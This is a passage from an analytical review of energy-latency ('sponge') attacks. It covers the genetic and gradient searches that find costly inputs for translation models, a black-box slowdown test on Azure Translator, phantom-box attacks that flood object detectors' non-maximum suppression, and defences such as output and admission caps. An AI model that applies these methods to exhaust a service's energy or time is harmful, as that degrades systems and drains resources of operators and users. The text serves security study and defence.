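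That figure is a strong argument against reserving the maximum for everybody, but it applies to a narrower problem than sponge examples. The waste comes from differences in length, and a server can see how long a prompt is when it arrives and limit the length of the answer. It can't tell in the same way which of two images of the same size will use more energy before the chip starts work. Sizing a vision system for its most demanding image would also take much less extra capacity if zero-skipping is the only saving the image can undo. At the 44% sparsity in the Cnvlutin example, even an image with no zeros would less than double the arithmetic.

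## The case for designing around the worst input

A system sized for ordinary inputs works well as long as inputs that take much more energy or time stay rare. Shumailov and colleagues argue that engineers can't count on this when strangers supply the inputs. In their view, each optimisation widens the gap between the average input and the worst one, and a capable attacker can find inputs close to the worst. If the engineers chose the battery, price or deadline based on the average, the system may fail when those inputs arrive.

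### The comparison with Spectre

Proponents of designing around the worst input cite the precedent of Spectre, an attack on ordinary computer processors that security researchers disclosed in 2018. To save time, a processor predicts which way a program will branch and carries out the next instructions before checking the prediction, a technique called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the instructions have already loaded data into its fast memory. An attacker can steer the prediction so that these instructions load something that depends on a secret, such as a password, and then recover the secret by timing later reads from memory. Speculative execution makes programs faster on average, and for decades hardly anyone treated it as a security problem.

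Shumailov and colleagues cite earlier research on attacks that involve energy management. Some of it concerns power oversubscription, where malicious customers can overload a datacentre's supply by causing power spikes on many machines at once. A 2004 paper covers draining the batteries of mobile computers, and a 2017 attack used a device's own energy controls to cause errors in its calculations.

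The comparison with Spectre is imperfect, because Spectre's data theft would be impossible without speculative execution, while zero-skipping barely raises the energy of the worst input. Zero-skipping creates a danger only where engineers rely on the saving, as with a drone whose battery lasts the flight only if many activations are zero. The argument is therefore strong against the drone's design but weak against zero-skipping in a machine with power to spare.

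### Two ways to make an input expensive

The study's attackers can submit inputs of a fixed size but can't touch the machine or change its settings. The system handles one input at a time on a single chip, and only the chip's own power and heat controls limit how many inputs the attackers can send. These conditions apply to the white-box, black-box and blind attackers described earlier, who differ in what they know and can measure.

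Shumailov and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why inputs of the same size should differ in energy use. Some inputs may make the model do more computation, and some may leave fewer zeros for the chip to skip.

The computation hypothesis is easiest to see in a translation model. Before the model processes a text, software called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, using a fixed dictionary of common words and word fragments. This is an optimisation, because a common word becomes a single token, which reduces the model's work. Unfamiliar text is cut into more tokens. In an example from Shumailov and colleagues, the tokeniser cuts "athazagoraphobia" (the fear of being forgotten) into 4 tokens. With one letter mistyped, the word is still 16 characters long but becomes 7 tokens. A string of the same length that alternates letters with slashes becomes 16 tokens, one for each character.

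The model then writes its translation one token at a time until it produces a marker that ends the sentence. Each step uses all the input tokens and everything written so far, so the work grows roughly as

work ∝ (input tokens) × (output tokens)

If an input has four times the usual number of tokens and its translation is also four times as long, the work rises about sixteenfold. Output length matters more, because the dictionary allows at most about one token per character of input, while the output continues until the model stops generating. An input can't change the size of the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token) in a standard translation model, because the designers fix it before training, although Shumailov and colleagues list it among the quantities an attacker can increase.

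The hypothesis about zeros applies to any network that uses ReLU, on any chip that skips zeros or compresses them in memory traffic. Under this hypothesis, the network runs the same sequence of layers for every input, but some inputs use more energy because they produce fewer zeros for the chip to skip or compress.

### The search for expensive inputs

Shumailov and colleagues found most of their sponge examples with a genetic algorithm. It starts with a pool of random sentences or images, runs each one through the model and scores it. The black-box version scores inputs only by measured time or energy, while the white-box version estimates the operations each input requires from the network's internals. The highest-scoring 10% become the parents of the next generation. For text, the algorithm joins the left half of one parent to the right half of another and then changes some words at random.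 For images, it takes some pixels from each parent and then alters about 1% of them.

The search takes little compute by the standards of the field. The main experiments used pools of 1,000 inputs and ran for 1,000 generations, but nearly all the text searches levelled off within about 100 generations, and a smaller pool did almost as well.

For images, a white-box attacker can also use the network's gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would change the activations. The study searches for the image that maximises

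Σ ‖a_l‖₂

where a_l is the list of activations in layer l, and ‖a_l‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. This doesn't work on text, because a sentence can't change by a small fraction of a word.

The objective only approximates energy use. Suppose a layer has three activations. The values 0, 0 and 6 score 6, while 2, 2 and 2 score about 3.5. The search therefore favors the first set, but a chip that skips zeros does three times as many multiplications on the second. Counting the non-zero values would track energy more closely, but a count changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. On most of the networks, larger activations did come with fewer zeros, so the objective worked, though it may have weakened the attack.

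### What they measured and how

The study used three platforms. The first was an Intel server processor with built-in counters that estimate its energy use. The second was an Nvidia GeForce 1080 Ti, a gaming graphics card with a 250-watt power limit and its own power sensor. The third was the simulator described earlier, which models a chip that skips zeros and compresses memory traffic. The simulator can't estimate running time.

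The language models were strong for their day. Some were versions of RoBERTa, which reads a text and returns a label, and the others were translation models built for WMT, a yearly competition. The table gives some results for the white-box search on the graphics card, each as a multiple of the figure for ordinary text of the same length.

| Task | Characters | Random text, energy | Sponge example, energy | Sponge example, time |
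|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar | 50 | 1.9× | 2.1× | 1.3× |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 50 | 2.0× | 2.2× | 1.3× |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 50 | 13.5× | 26.6× | 20.6× |
| English to French | 15 | 2.7× | 4.3× | 3.9× |
| English to German (WMT16) | 15 | 1.6× | 27.8× | 24.2× |
| English to German (WMT18) | 15 | 1.4× | 30.8× | 26.5× |
| English to Russian (WMT19) | 15 | 2.8× | 26.4× | 22.9× |

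In the WMT18 row, an ordinary 15-character text used 28.4 joules over 0.27 seconds, an average of 105 watts. The sponge example used 875 joules over 7.25 seconds, or 121 watts. Power rose by only about 15%, so nearly all the extra energy came from running longer. (The paper labels these times as milliseconds, but 28 joules in 0.27 milliseconds would mean a power draw of over 100,000 watts.) Random text raised the energy by only a factor of 1.4, so a search was needed to find text that kept this translator generating output.

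The first two rows show the effects of reading and writing separately. A model that judges grammar reads the text once and returns a label, so a sponge example can only give it more tokens to read. Sponge examples roughly doubled its energy use, and random text raised it nearly as much. Energy use on the pronoun task rose more than 26-fold even though that task produces no text either, and Shumailov and colleagues don't explain why.

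### How solid is the factor of 30?

The abstract reports that sponge examples "frequently" increase both time and energy by a factor of 30, which is generous given the full results. These cover 13 combinations of task and input length. On the graphics card, energy rose more than 20-fold in four of them and by a factor of 2.2 or less in six. The factor of 30 applies to the translators into German and Russian, not to language models in general.

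The measurements also suggest that something other than the models set the maximum energy use for these translators. On the simulated chip, sponge examples for the German and Russian models used 48.4, 49.6 and 47.9 joules, each with a standard deviation below a ten-thousandth of a joule. Energy use for ordinary texts varied by hundreds of millijoules. A random search is unlikely to find inputs whose energy use matches to five digits unless the translations all stopped at the same point. The most likely explanation is a maximum answer length set in the translation software. If so, the factor of 30 is the ratio between that maximum and a normal answer, and halving the maximum would have roughly halved the factor.

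This also casts doubt on the paper's expectation that the effect will be much larger for longer texts. The effect grew with length on the three labelling tasks, but the laboratory tests on translators reported only 15-character inputs. If a fixed maximum limits the answer that uses the most energy, a longer text lengthens the ordinary answer and narrows the gap between the two.

The energy factor also depends on how much energy ordinary texts use. In a separate experiment on the WMT16 German model, the factor on the same kind of graphics card was 41 instead of 28. The sponge examples used 260 joules in that experiment and 239 in the other. Most of the difference came from the ordinary texts, which used 6.4 and 8.6 joules respectively.

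The first version of "Sponge Examples: Energy-Latency Attacks on Neural Networks", from June 2020, claimed that its attacks increased energy use by a factor of 10 to 200. The 2021 revision replaced this range with a factor of 30 and added a test on a commercial service.

### Attackers who know less

The study reports that searches on the English-to-French translator worked even when the attacker could only time responses or measure energy, with no view of the model's internals. Inputs chosen because they took a long time on the graphics card also used more energy on the simulated chip. Time was the noisier guide because it varies with the state of the hardware, but it is the only one of the two that any remote user can measure.

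The blind attacker did much less well. Shumailov and colleagues took inputs found on the WMT16 German translator and ran them on three others. On the graphics card, energy rose by a factor of 2.8 on the French model, 1.8 on the WMT18 German model and 2.7 on the Russian one. On the processor, the factors were 2.0 to 2.5. On the graphics card, white-box searches on the same three models had reached 4.3, 30.8 and 26.4, and random text 2.7, 1.4 and 2.8. The two experiments used different ordinary texts for comparison, so the factors are only roughly comparable, but there is little evidence that transferred inputs raised energy more than random text did.

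An attacker who sends random text to the pronoun model multiplies its energy use by 13.5, without searching for inputs or knowing anything about the model. Shumailov and colleagues compare this to barrage jamming, which blocks radio signals by filling the band with noise.

### The test on Microsoft's translator

The best-known result concerns Microsoft's commercial service Azure Translator. Researchers who knew nothing about the underlying model evolved 50-character texts in pools of 500 for 50 generations, scoring each text by how long the service took to reply. They repeated the search four times, and every run found texts that took several seconds, up to about 6. The service returned translations thousands of characters long with confidence scores above 0.9, so its own quality measure did not reveal the problem. Some slow texts became fast later in a run, which the researchers attribute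 to caching, but the search kept finding new slow texts.

Shumailov and colleagues report an average of 1 millisecond for ordinary text, which makes 6 seconds a 6,000-fold increase. The 6 seconds is credible, but 1 millisecond is hard to accept as a normal response time. According to Microsoft's *Service limits*, texts of up to 100 characters typically take 150 to 300 milliseconds. An August 2020 answer on Microsoft's support forum, *Timeout limitation in Azure Cognitive Services* (2020), gives the same range, so the service has not just become slower since the test. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 1 millisecond would need a server less than 100 kilometres away, and Shumailov and colleagues say only that Azure's servers were on the same continent.

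The baseline might exclude network delay, come from cached answers, or contain the same confusion of seconds and milliseconds as the results table. Six seconds is an increase of 20 to 40 times over Microsoft's own range, which is the safer figure to quote and agrees well with the laboratory results on translators. The larger figure still circulates. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), a paper on attacks against a different type of network, repeats the baseline of about 1 millisecond. Shumailov and colleagues also suggest that Azure's energy use probably rose by a factor in the thousands, but this inference depends on the same doubtful baseline.

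The ratio hardly matters to a person waiting. The translator took about 6 seconds over a text shorter than this sentence, and the service timed out at 13 seconds, according to the 2020 forum answer. The request cost no more than usual and used no extra hourly quota, because Microsoft calculates both by the number of characters.

The group paid for about 200,000 queries. They ran the test at night in the datacentre's time zone, when cooling is easier. They sent one text at a time and limited each to 50 characters, although the service accepted 10,000. They then notified Microsoft and shared a draft of the paper with the Azure team.

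The disclosure led to an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on machine learning. Shumailov and colleagues worked with Microsoft to add sponge examples to the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which the company had compiled with MITRE, an American non-profit known for its catalogues of hacking techniques, and 11 other organisations. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) announced the matrix in October of that year.

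Its successor, MITRE's ATLAS, still includes them. MITRE's *Cost Harvesting* separates attacks that send many simple queries from attacks that send a few complex ones. Sponge examples are in the second group, which MITRE's *Resource-Intensive Queries* warns may be harder to detect and block than a flood. An entry in the catalogue tells analysts that a technique exists but isn't evidence that criminals use it. The entry also recommends sponge examples for "vision and language models" alike, although the study's own results show that they don't work equally well on both.

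### Why images resist

On image classifiers, the worst inputs the study found used only about 1–3% more energy than ordinary photographs. On the simulated chip, ResNet-18, a small and widely used network, used 51.7 millijoules for a photograph and 53.4 for the best sponge image. The gradient-based search produced most of the increases. The genetic search reached only 51.8 millijoules on ResNet-18, and on MobileNet v2, a network designed for phones, its images used slightly less energy than photographs.

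Software crops or rescales each picture to a fixed size before an image classifier processes it, and the network then runs its layers once and returns a label. No tokeniser can split the same picture into four times as many pieces, and the network has no end marker that an attacker could delay. An attacker can therefore only undo the energy savings the chip gets from skipping zeros.

Random text makes a language model do more computation because the tokeniser breaks it into many pieces, but random pixels made ResNet-18 use 4% less energy than photographs did. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that noise contains few of the features the network has learned to recognise, so more activations end up at zero. They had to adjust their genetic search because mixing in too much noise undid its progress.

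*The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) re-examines both searches and derives simpler image attacks that raise energy use about as much in a fraction of the computing time. The increase is still only a few per cent.

The image figures depend on the simulator, because the effect was too small to see on the graphics card. The card's energy readings had a standard deviation of more than 15%, several times the size of the increase, because it kept switching between performance modes as it heated up and cooled down. A 3% increase on a simulated chip that skips zeros is therefore weak evidence about the effect on a GPU that mostly doesn't.

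Shumailov and colleagues also report that they pushed the GPU past the temperature at which it throttles a number of times, and sometimes crashed its drivers, the software through which the computer controls the card. They don't say how often this happened or with which models. Reaching the throttling temperature is unremarkable, since any long, heavy workload can heat a graphics card that much. A driver crash is more serious because it stops the card for every program using it, but without a count or a cause, the evidence is only anecdotal.

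### What the experiments leave out

Servers usually process many requests together, while the experiments used one at a time. Batching could make an attack milder if the chip has spare capacity for other people's requests while the sponge example runs, or worse if every request in the batch has to wait for the slowest one. Shumailov and colleagues call their tests a starting point and suggest that several samples might be made to interact.

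The missing rate limit matters more for finding sponge examples than for using them. A black-box search needs a great many queries, as the Azure test shows, and a limit of a few hundred a day per customer would make it very slow. The limit helps little once someone has a working input, and an attacker with a copy of the model can search on their own hardware. The paper's statement that rate limiting is "not enough" is right, but rate limits do make the attack harder for those who know least about the model.

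The measurements are also hard to reproduce. The group sometimes found that energy and time differed by up to a factor of 10 between two servers with similar configurations, and they warn that results vary with the hardware and even with the weather. That is larger than most of the increases in the language results. Ratios measured on a single machine under steady conditions can still be valid despite this variation, but an absolute figure such as 7.25 seconds does not carry over to other machines, so a designer who wants to know how slow a particular device might become has to measure that device.

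The models are also old (the translators and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019), so the factor of 30 does not measure current chatbots. The reasoning about variable output applies to any model that determines the length of its own output, and later researchers have looked for prompts that exploit this in newer systems. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey of the field, credits Shumailov and colleagues with the seminal work and covers later attacks on object detectors, hardware optimisations and networks that vary their own depth. Other attacks alter the model instead of the input, by tampering with its training data or, in a method called SkipSponge, directly with its weights.

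### Planning for the worst

Shumailov and colleagues want designers to analyse the worst case as well as the average. To stop attackers draining a battery, they propose a cut-off that makes the device abandon any input that uses far more energy than normal. A cut-off is less help against attacks that cause missed deadlines, because abandoning an input leaves a car's vision system with no answer. For these systems they recommend designing for worst-case performance and adding a fallback, such as the one in draft safety standards under which a confused self-driving car slows to a stop in its lane and alerts the driver. They also recommend that engineers search for sponge examples before release, since inputs that take unusually large amounts of energy or time can occur by accident.

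The extra time a designer must allow for the worst input depends on the kind of network. The camera system from earlier normally needs 60 milliseconds for a frame and has a deadline of 100. If its running time rose by the same 3% as energy did on the simulated chip, the worst frame that the study's methods could find would take about 62 milliseconds, using up 2 of the 40 milliseconds of slack. If the same system also had to wait for a text model that an input could slow 26-fold, a step that normally takes 60 milliseconds could take about 1.6 seconds, and no affordable amount of extra hardware would make the system meet its deadline. The designer would have to limit the length of the model's output.

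Planning for the worst input is therefore cheap for the networks that proved hard to attack. For those that proved easy to attack, it means limiting the amount of computation, because hardware that could handle the worst case would cost too much. The study supports the conclusion that an attacker's gain depends on how much an optimisation was saving and on whether anything stops the computation from growing. This is narrower than its claim that a capable attacker will always be able to exploit optimisations across the whole system.

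## The case that measured attacks overstate the exposure

Shumailov and colleagues' measurements can be accurate even if working systems are in little danger. An amplification factor describes one attack on one model with one set of settings, and changing any of these can remove most of the effect. Slowing one component also may not make a system fail, because that component may account for little of the running time and the system may have time to spare.

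The factor of about 30 for translators probably reflects a single software setting, the maximum answer length. According to Gu and colleagues, a survey done for a later attack, NMTSloth, found that 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models had a limit of 500 to 600 tokens. That is far longer than a normal translation, so a large factor on these models may reflect the limit more than the attack.

The slowdown factor also depends on how long ordinary inputs take. DeepSloth is an attack on networks that stop early on easy images. In one test, the early layers ran on a small device and the rest in the cloud, and the attack sent nearly every image to the cloud. The average delay rose to about 11 milliseconds on two sets of test images, from 0.5 milliseconds on one and 7.4 on the other, so the slowdown was 22 times on the first set and 1.5 times on the second.

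Few researchers have repeated other groups' experiments. Gu and colleagues mention one group that could not reproduce the original sponge results on image classifiers. The most thorough check covers attacks on object detectors, so those attacks are the best test of the sceptical case.

### How non-maximum suppression works

The image classifiers that Shumailov and colleagues tested were hard to slow down because they do almost the same computation for every picture. An object detector finds the objects in an image and draws a box around each one. Many detectors run an extra step after the neural network, and the amount of computation in that step depends on what the network found.

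Detectors such as YOLO, a family of models widely used on live video, learn to predict several boxes for the same object, as *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) explains. A photograph of one cat may therefore produce a cluster of overlapping boxes. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Overload*, divide it into four tasks:

1. Discard every box whose confidence score is below a threshold.
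2. Sort the remaining boxes by confidence.
3. Calculate how much the boxes overlap, pair by pair.
4. Delete each box that overlaps too much with a more confident one.

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose two boxes measure 10 by 10 pixels and one sits 2 pixels to the right of the other. They share 80 pixels and cover 120, so the overlap is 0.67. If the threshold is 0.5, NMS deletes the less confident box.

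Comparing pairs of boxes takes the most computation. A set of n boxes contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 boxes make 4,950 pairs and 10,000 boxes make about 50 million. The usual form of NMS doesn't always compare every pair. It takes the most confident box, deletes every box that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. If 1,000 boxes overlap heavily on one object, 999 comparisons leave a single box. If none of them overlap, NMS compares all 499,500 pairs.

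The confidence filter saves computation because an ordinary photograph leaves few boxes to compare. In one experiment that Gu and colleagues describe, about 100 boxes passed the filter. An attacker can undo this saving with an image that makes the network confident about thousands of empty boxes, preferably spread out so that they aren't removed for overlapping.

### Attacks that flood the detector

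The 2019 Daedalus attack aimed to fill the output with false detections by shrinking the predicted boxes so that NMS could no longer merge them. In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira and colleagues (2023) aimed to cause delay instead. They computed a single pattern of pixel changes that an attacker can add to many images. The pattern creates phantom objects but preserves the detections of real ones, which makes the attack harder to notice. They tested it only on digital images and left physical versions, such as a translucent patch on the camera lens, to future work.

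Chen and colleagues ran their attack on the Jetson NX, another of Nvidia's small computers. The median time for an ordinary image was 16.4 milliseconds on YOLOv5s, a small detector, and 11.5 on the even smaller YOLOv5n. The attack images took 13 and 11 times as long on average, or roughly 210 and 130 milliseconds. On YOLOv5s, more than 90% of the attack images each produced over 20,000 phantom objects.

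The attack could not have produced many more boxes, because the model can predict at most 25,200 per image in *Overload*'s configuration. YOLOv5 lays three grids with a total of 8,400 cells over a 640 by 640 image and predicts three boxes for each cell. The attack also worked on other GPUs, but Chen and colleagues found that its strength depended on the hardware.

Later attacks produced larger increases, but the figures measure different things. Schoof, Koffas and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond PhantomSponges*, changed the sizes of the phantom boxes so that they overlapped less, which increased the time spent on NMS by up to 550%. That figure excludes the time the network itself takes. *Bit Flip Induced Latency Attacks in Object Detection* (2025) describes an attack that tampers with the model's stored weights. With 31 flipped bits, up to 38,000 boxes reached NMS and the delay rose 20.4-fold,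 to 71.6 milliseconds. The normal delay must have been about 3.5 milliseconds, and the slowed model would still meet a 100-millisecond deadline.

In *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception*, Muller, Song and colleagues (2025) used a projector to put the attack pattern into the scene in front of the camera. They report that the number of detected objects rose by 506% on average and that delays reached 8.1 seconds. This is the strongest evidence that the attack can work in the physical world, though the attacker needs equipment near the target.

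An attacker may also have to choose between a long delay and a hidden one. Gu and colleagues examined the figures for a 2026 attack on YOLOv5s. Its most aggressive version raised the number of boxes entering NMS from 101 to about 19,000 and the total time from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card. Boxes increased 188-fold but running time only 2.7-fold, so counting boxes greatly exaggerates the delay. The detector also found only 18% of the objects it had found before the attack. A stealthier version, which took 24 milliseconds, left 64% of those objects detected.

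### An independent test

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2025), in *Latency NMS Attacks*, built a testing framework called EVADE to learn whether such attacks would work in realistic deployments. They concluded that NMS latency attacks in their current form are "just fantasy". Two of the three, Monteuuis and Petit, work at the chip company Qualcomm. They also co-authored the projector study and *CP-FREEZER* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), which describes an attack on cars that share sensor data by radio. That attack pushed the processing time for one frame beyond 3 seconds on a real vehicle testbed. Their objection therefore concerns one family of attacks, and they accept that some other attacks on running time work.

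According to Gu and colleagues, the EVADE tests covered the four NMS attacks with public code, which were Daedalus, *Phantom Sponges*, *Overload* and *Beyond PhantomSponges*. Monteuuis and colleagues generated 114 sets of attack images and used 7 hardware platforms, 15 YOLO models and 3 datasets. They also tried 3 formats for exporting a trained model to other software and model versions that store numbers as 8-bit integers.

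The attacks did not carry over from one YOLO version to another, or between small and large models of the same version, so an attacker would have to know exactly which model the target runs. The universal patterns also failed on images from a different dataset, even when both datasets were driving scenes. Changing the export format did not stop the attacks, and *Overload* also worked on the 8-bit models.

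These failures matter most for products with private or retrained models, because YOLO's trained weights are public and an attacker can copy the exact target if a company uses them unchanged. Another group, whose work Gu and colleagues describe, assembled phantom objects from parts collected in advance and got them past Google's commercial image service without knowing its model. That experiment is evidence that phantom objects can transfer, but it did not measure whether the service slowed down.

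Monteuuis and colleagues separately timed NMS on each platform with artificial sets of boxes of different sizes, then compared the times with the 100 to 500 milliseconds that various applications allow. On a GPU, NMS stayed within those limits for any number of boxes that the models could produce.

On an ordinary processor (CPU), the delay depended on the model. YOLOv5 can send about 25,000 boxes to NMS, and at that number the delay could reach 2 seconds. YOLOv8 can send only about 8,000, because it predicts one box per cell instead of three, and its delay stayed below 500 milliseconds. These results fit the growth in the number of pairs, since three times as many boxes make about nine times as many pairs. The choice of chip and model version can therefore decide whether an attack matters.

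The GPU result is hard to reconcile with the 210 milliseconds that Chen and colleagues measured on the Jetson, which exceeds the lower end of that range. Both could be correct if the experiments used different NMS software or ran NMS on different parts of the computer. Gu and colleagues note that the original studies often left out the settings that affect the results most, including the image size, the confidence threshold, the maximum number of boxes passed to NMS and the version of NMS. Without these settings, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement comes from the attacks.

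The conclusion also depends on the deadline. The 2026 attack on YOLOv5s was designed on the assumption that a highly automated car must process a frame within 30 milliseconds. Its aggressive version missed that deadline and its stealthier version met it, but both would easily meet a deadline of 100 milliseconds. No general standard sets the deadline, because the acceptable delay depends on the car's speed, its braking distance and how often its sensors deliver data.

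### Boxes going in and boxes coming out

All three defences that Monteuuis and colleagues tried brought the number of boxes left after NMS back to about normal. The best known only lowers the maximum number of detections that the software reports. Reducing it from 300 to 10 cut the number of boxes under attack from 152–300 to 6–8, compared with 5 for ordinary images.

Gu and colleagues object that this limit caps the number of detections reported, not the number of boxes NMS processes. The YOLO software filters the boxes by confidence, sorts them, keeps at most 30,000, and runs NMS on all of those. It discards detections above the reporting limit only after NMS has finished. If 20,000 phantom boxes pass the filter, NMS processes all 20,000 even though the software will report only 10.

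The count of reported boxes doesn't show whether the attacks slowed NMS, because a limit of 10 keeps that count at 10 or fewer however long NMS took. Monteuuis and colleagues counted boxes because counts are easier to reproduce across different hardware than times, but the time NMS takes depends on the number of boxes that enter it.

Gu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of limit. An *admission cap* restricts how much work may enter a compute-heavy stage, and an *emission cap* restricts how many results may leave it. The reporting limit of 10 is an emission cap. The 30,000-box limit before NMS is an admission cap, but it has no effect because neither YOLOv5 nor YOLOv8 can produce that many boxes at the usual image size. With 20,000 phantom boxes, a limit of 1,000 would reduce the largest possible number of comparisons from about 200 million to about 500,000.

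An emission cap can also save work if the software stops as soon as it has enough results. To keep 10 boxes out of 20,000, the one-by-one version of NMS then needs at most about 200,000 comparisons after sorting. The standard YOLO software doesn't stop early, so the cap saves it no work. A language model takes one more step for each token it writes, so limiting the length of its answer limits the work of writing it, though not the work of reading the prompt.

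Even when an emission cap doesn't speed up NMS, it protects the stages that follow. The software that plans a car's path, for example, receives at most 10 objects per frame. But the cap may also drop real objects. Monteuuis and colleagues chose 10 to match the largest number of objects in a single image from a standard photo collection, and a busy street can easily contain more.

The objection weakens the evidence for this fix but does not overturn the GPU result. If NMS finishes in time with the largest number of boxes a model can produce, a stronger attack can't make it late by adding more. Testing that maximum directly is a better way to find the limit than trying four attacks that may not be the strongest.

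The test still has weaknesses. Artificial boxes may overlap more or less than an attacker's, which would affect the running time of some versions of NMS. Timing NMS alone also leaves out the effects of heat and of other programs competing for the same chip. Monteuuis and colleagues tested only the YOLO family and left out the projector attack because its code was not public. They predict that it has the same weaknesses as *Phantom Sponges*.

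Newer detectors such as YOLOv10 and the DETR family avoid the problem by removing NMS. They learn to predict one box per object, so there are no duplicates to delete, and the number of predictions is fixed. Gu and colleagues cite tests in which attack images changed the running time of such detectors by no more than 1%. But *TrackFlood* (2026) describes an attack in which the phantom objects instead slow the next stage, where software follows objects from frame to frame.

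### From a slower stage to a missed deadline

A detector is usually one of several stages that run in sequence. Suppose the whole sequence normally takes a time T, and one stage accounts for a share f of it. That stage takes fT and the others take (1 − f)T. If an attack makes the stage A times slower and changes nothing else, the new total is

(1 − f)T + A × fT = T × [1 + f(A − 1)]

Dividing by T gives the rule in Gu and colleagues' survey:

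end-to-end factor = 1 + f(A − 1)

The system misses a deadline D only if the new total is longer than D. Rearranging for A gives the slowdown the attacker needs:

A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f

Take a camera system that normally needs 20 milliseconds per frame, of which NMS takes 10%, or 2 milliseconds. At 30 frames per second, a new frame arrives about every 33 milliseconds, so D is 33. The slack is 13 milliseconds, and NMS has to grow from 2 to more than 15 milliseconds to use it up. The formula gives the same answer:

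A > 1 + (33/20 − 1)/0.1 = 7.5

An attack that makes NMS five times slower would therefore do no harm here. It would add 8 milliseconds, so the frame would be ready after 28.

The required slowdown changes a great deal with the share of time the stage takes and with the deadline. For the same 20-millisecond system:

| Stage's share of normal running time | Slowdown needed to miss 33 ms | Slowdown needed to miss 100 ms |
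|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33.5× | 201× |
| 10% | 7.5× | 41× |
| 25% | 3.6× | 17× |
| 50% | 2.3× | 9× |

Schoof and colleagues reported a 550% increase in NMS time, which means that NMS takes 6.5 times as long. If a frame normally takes 20 milliseconds and the deadline is 33 milliseconds, the effect depends on how much of the 20 milliseconds NMS normally takes. If it takes 10%, the frame is ready after 31 milliseconds and meets the deadline. If it takes 20%, the frame needs 42 milliseconds and misses it. Gu and colleagues complain that few studies report the share, the normal total time and the deadline together, so a reader usually can't tell which case applies.

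The formula also shows why a limit on the number of boxes can matter more than the quality of the attack. Suppose NMS in this system takes 12 milliseconds when the model produces its maximum number of boxes. The largest possible slowdown is then 6-fold, below the 7.5-fold required, so no image can make the system late. The EVADE hardware test applied the same reasoning to real chips.

A system is not always protected when the attacked stage takes a small share of its running time, though. In an attack on object tracking that Gu and colleagues cite, the tracking stage became about 454 times slower on average and the whole camera system about 28 times slower, a delay few systems have enough slack to absorb. By the formula, tracking would normally have taken about 6% of the system's running time.

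The rule applies when the stages run one after another and the attack affects only one of them. If NMS runs on the processor while the GPU works on the next frame, some of the delay may disappear. The delay is longer than the rule predicts if the extra work heats the chip until it throttles, which slows every stage, or if late frames pile up in a queue.

The sceptical argument is strongest for systems with deadlines, because slack absorbs small delays completely. Any extra energy use, however, drains the battery. If a stage uses 10% of the energy for each frame and an attack makes it use 7.5 times as much, the total rises by 65%. A device that spent all its battery on this work would run for about 61% of its normal time, even if it never missed a deadline. The effect would be much smaller in a drone, whose motors use most of the power, than in a stationary camera. The NMS studies described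 here report delays and box counts, so how much energy these attacks waste is still unknown.

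## Does the content of an input change energy use on real chips?

An attack image slows an object detector by giving it more boxes to compare, and a sponge sentence slows a translation model by making it generate more text. An image classifier, however, carries out the same sequence of multiplications for every picture of a given size, so any difference in energy has to come from the values it multiplies.

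Values can affect energy in two ways. One is zero-skipping, which saves energy and usually time.

The other is switching. A wire uses dynamic energy only when it changes state, which the activity term α in the energy equation describes. If an 8-bit input goes from 00000000 to 11111111, eight wires change, and the changes ripple through the adders behind them. If the input stays at 00000000, almost nothing changes, even though the multiplication still takes a cycle. Some chips exploit this. Eyeriss, the research chip that compresses runs of zeros, also stops a multiplier from switching for one cycle when its input is zero, which engineers call gating.

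In principle, run time can show whether an input saves energy through skipped operations or through less switching in the circuits. Skipping operations shortens the run, while less switching lowers power without changing the run time. An attacker who wants to make a chip miss a deadline therefore needs one that skips operations, but an attacker who wants to drain a battery can exploit either effect.

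Input values can also affect running time through frequency scaling. Values that cause more switching raise the chip's power, and a chip at its power limit lowers its clock frequency, so the same work takes longer. Hertzbleed, a 2022 attack on ordinary computer processors, used this effect to recover secrets from timing alone.

### The most an image can take back

For skipping, simple arithmetic gives a limit on what any image can do. Shumailov and colleagues report an "energy ratio" for each image network they simulated. This is the energy used by a chip that skips zeros and compresses its memory traffic, divided by the energy used by the same chip without those features. On ordinary photographs, the ratio for ResNet-18 was 0.871. Even an image that left no zeros at all would only bring the ratio up to 1, so if r is the ratio on ordinary inputs,

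largest possible increase = 1/r − 1 = 1/0.871 − 1 ≈ 0.15

On one image network, no image can raise energy use by more than about 15%. The best image the researchers found raised it by 3.1%, about a fifth of that maximum. DenseNet-161, another image network, had a ratio of 0.711, which gives a maximum increase of about 41%. The best image for that network raised energy use by 2.2%, about a twentieth of the maximum.

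These ceilings are low because the simulated chip wasn't saving much energy to begin with. Only 13% of ResNet-18's values are zero on an ordinary photograph. About 40% are zero immediately after a ReLU, but the many values produced elsewhere, such as the direct outputs of multiplication layers, are almost never exactly zero.

Even 15% and 41% are too generous, because some activations stay at zero whatever the picture. Shumailov and colleagues looked for these with a method called interval bound propagation. They started from the full range of values that each pixel may take and calculated the range that each activation could reach as a result. If the range of an activation runs from zero to zero, no image can switch it on. Counting all the others as non-zero gives a tighter limit:

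| Network | Energy ratio, photographs | Ceiling from the ratio | Extra energy found | Non-zero values, photographs | Non-zero values, best sponge image | Most that could be non-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.871 | 15% | 3.1% | 86.9% | 89.6% | 98.1% |
| MobileNet v2 | 0.821 | 22% | 2.9% | 87.3% | 89.0% | 99.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.755 | 32% | 3.6% | 80.4% | 82.6% | 82.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.711 | 41% | 2.2% | 75.1% | 76.4% | 81.1% |

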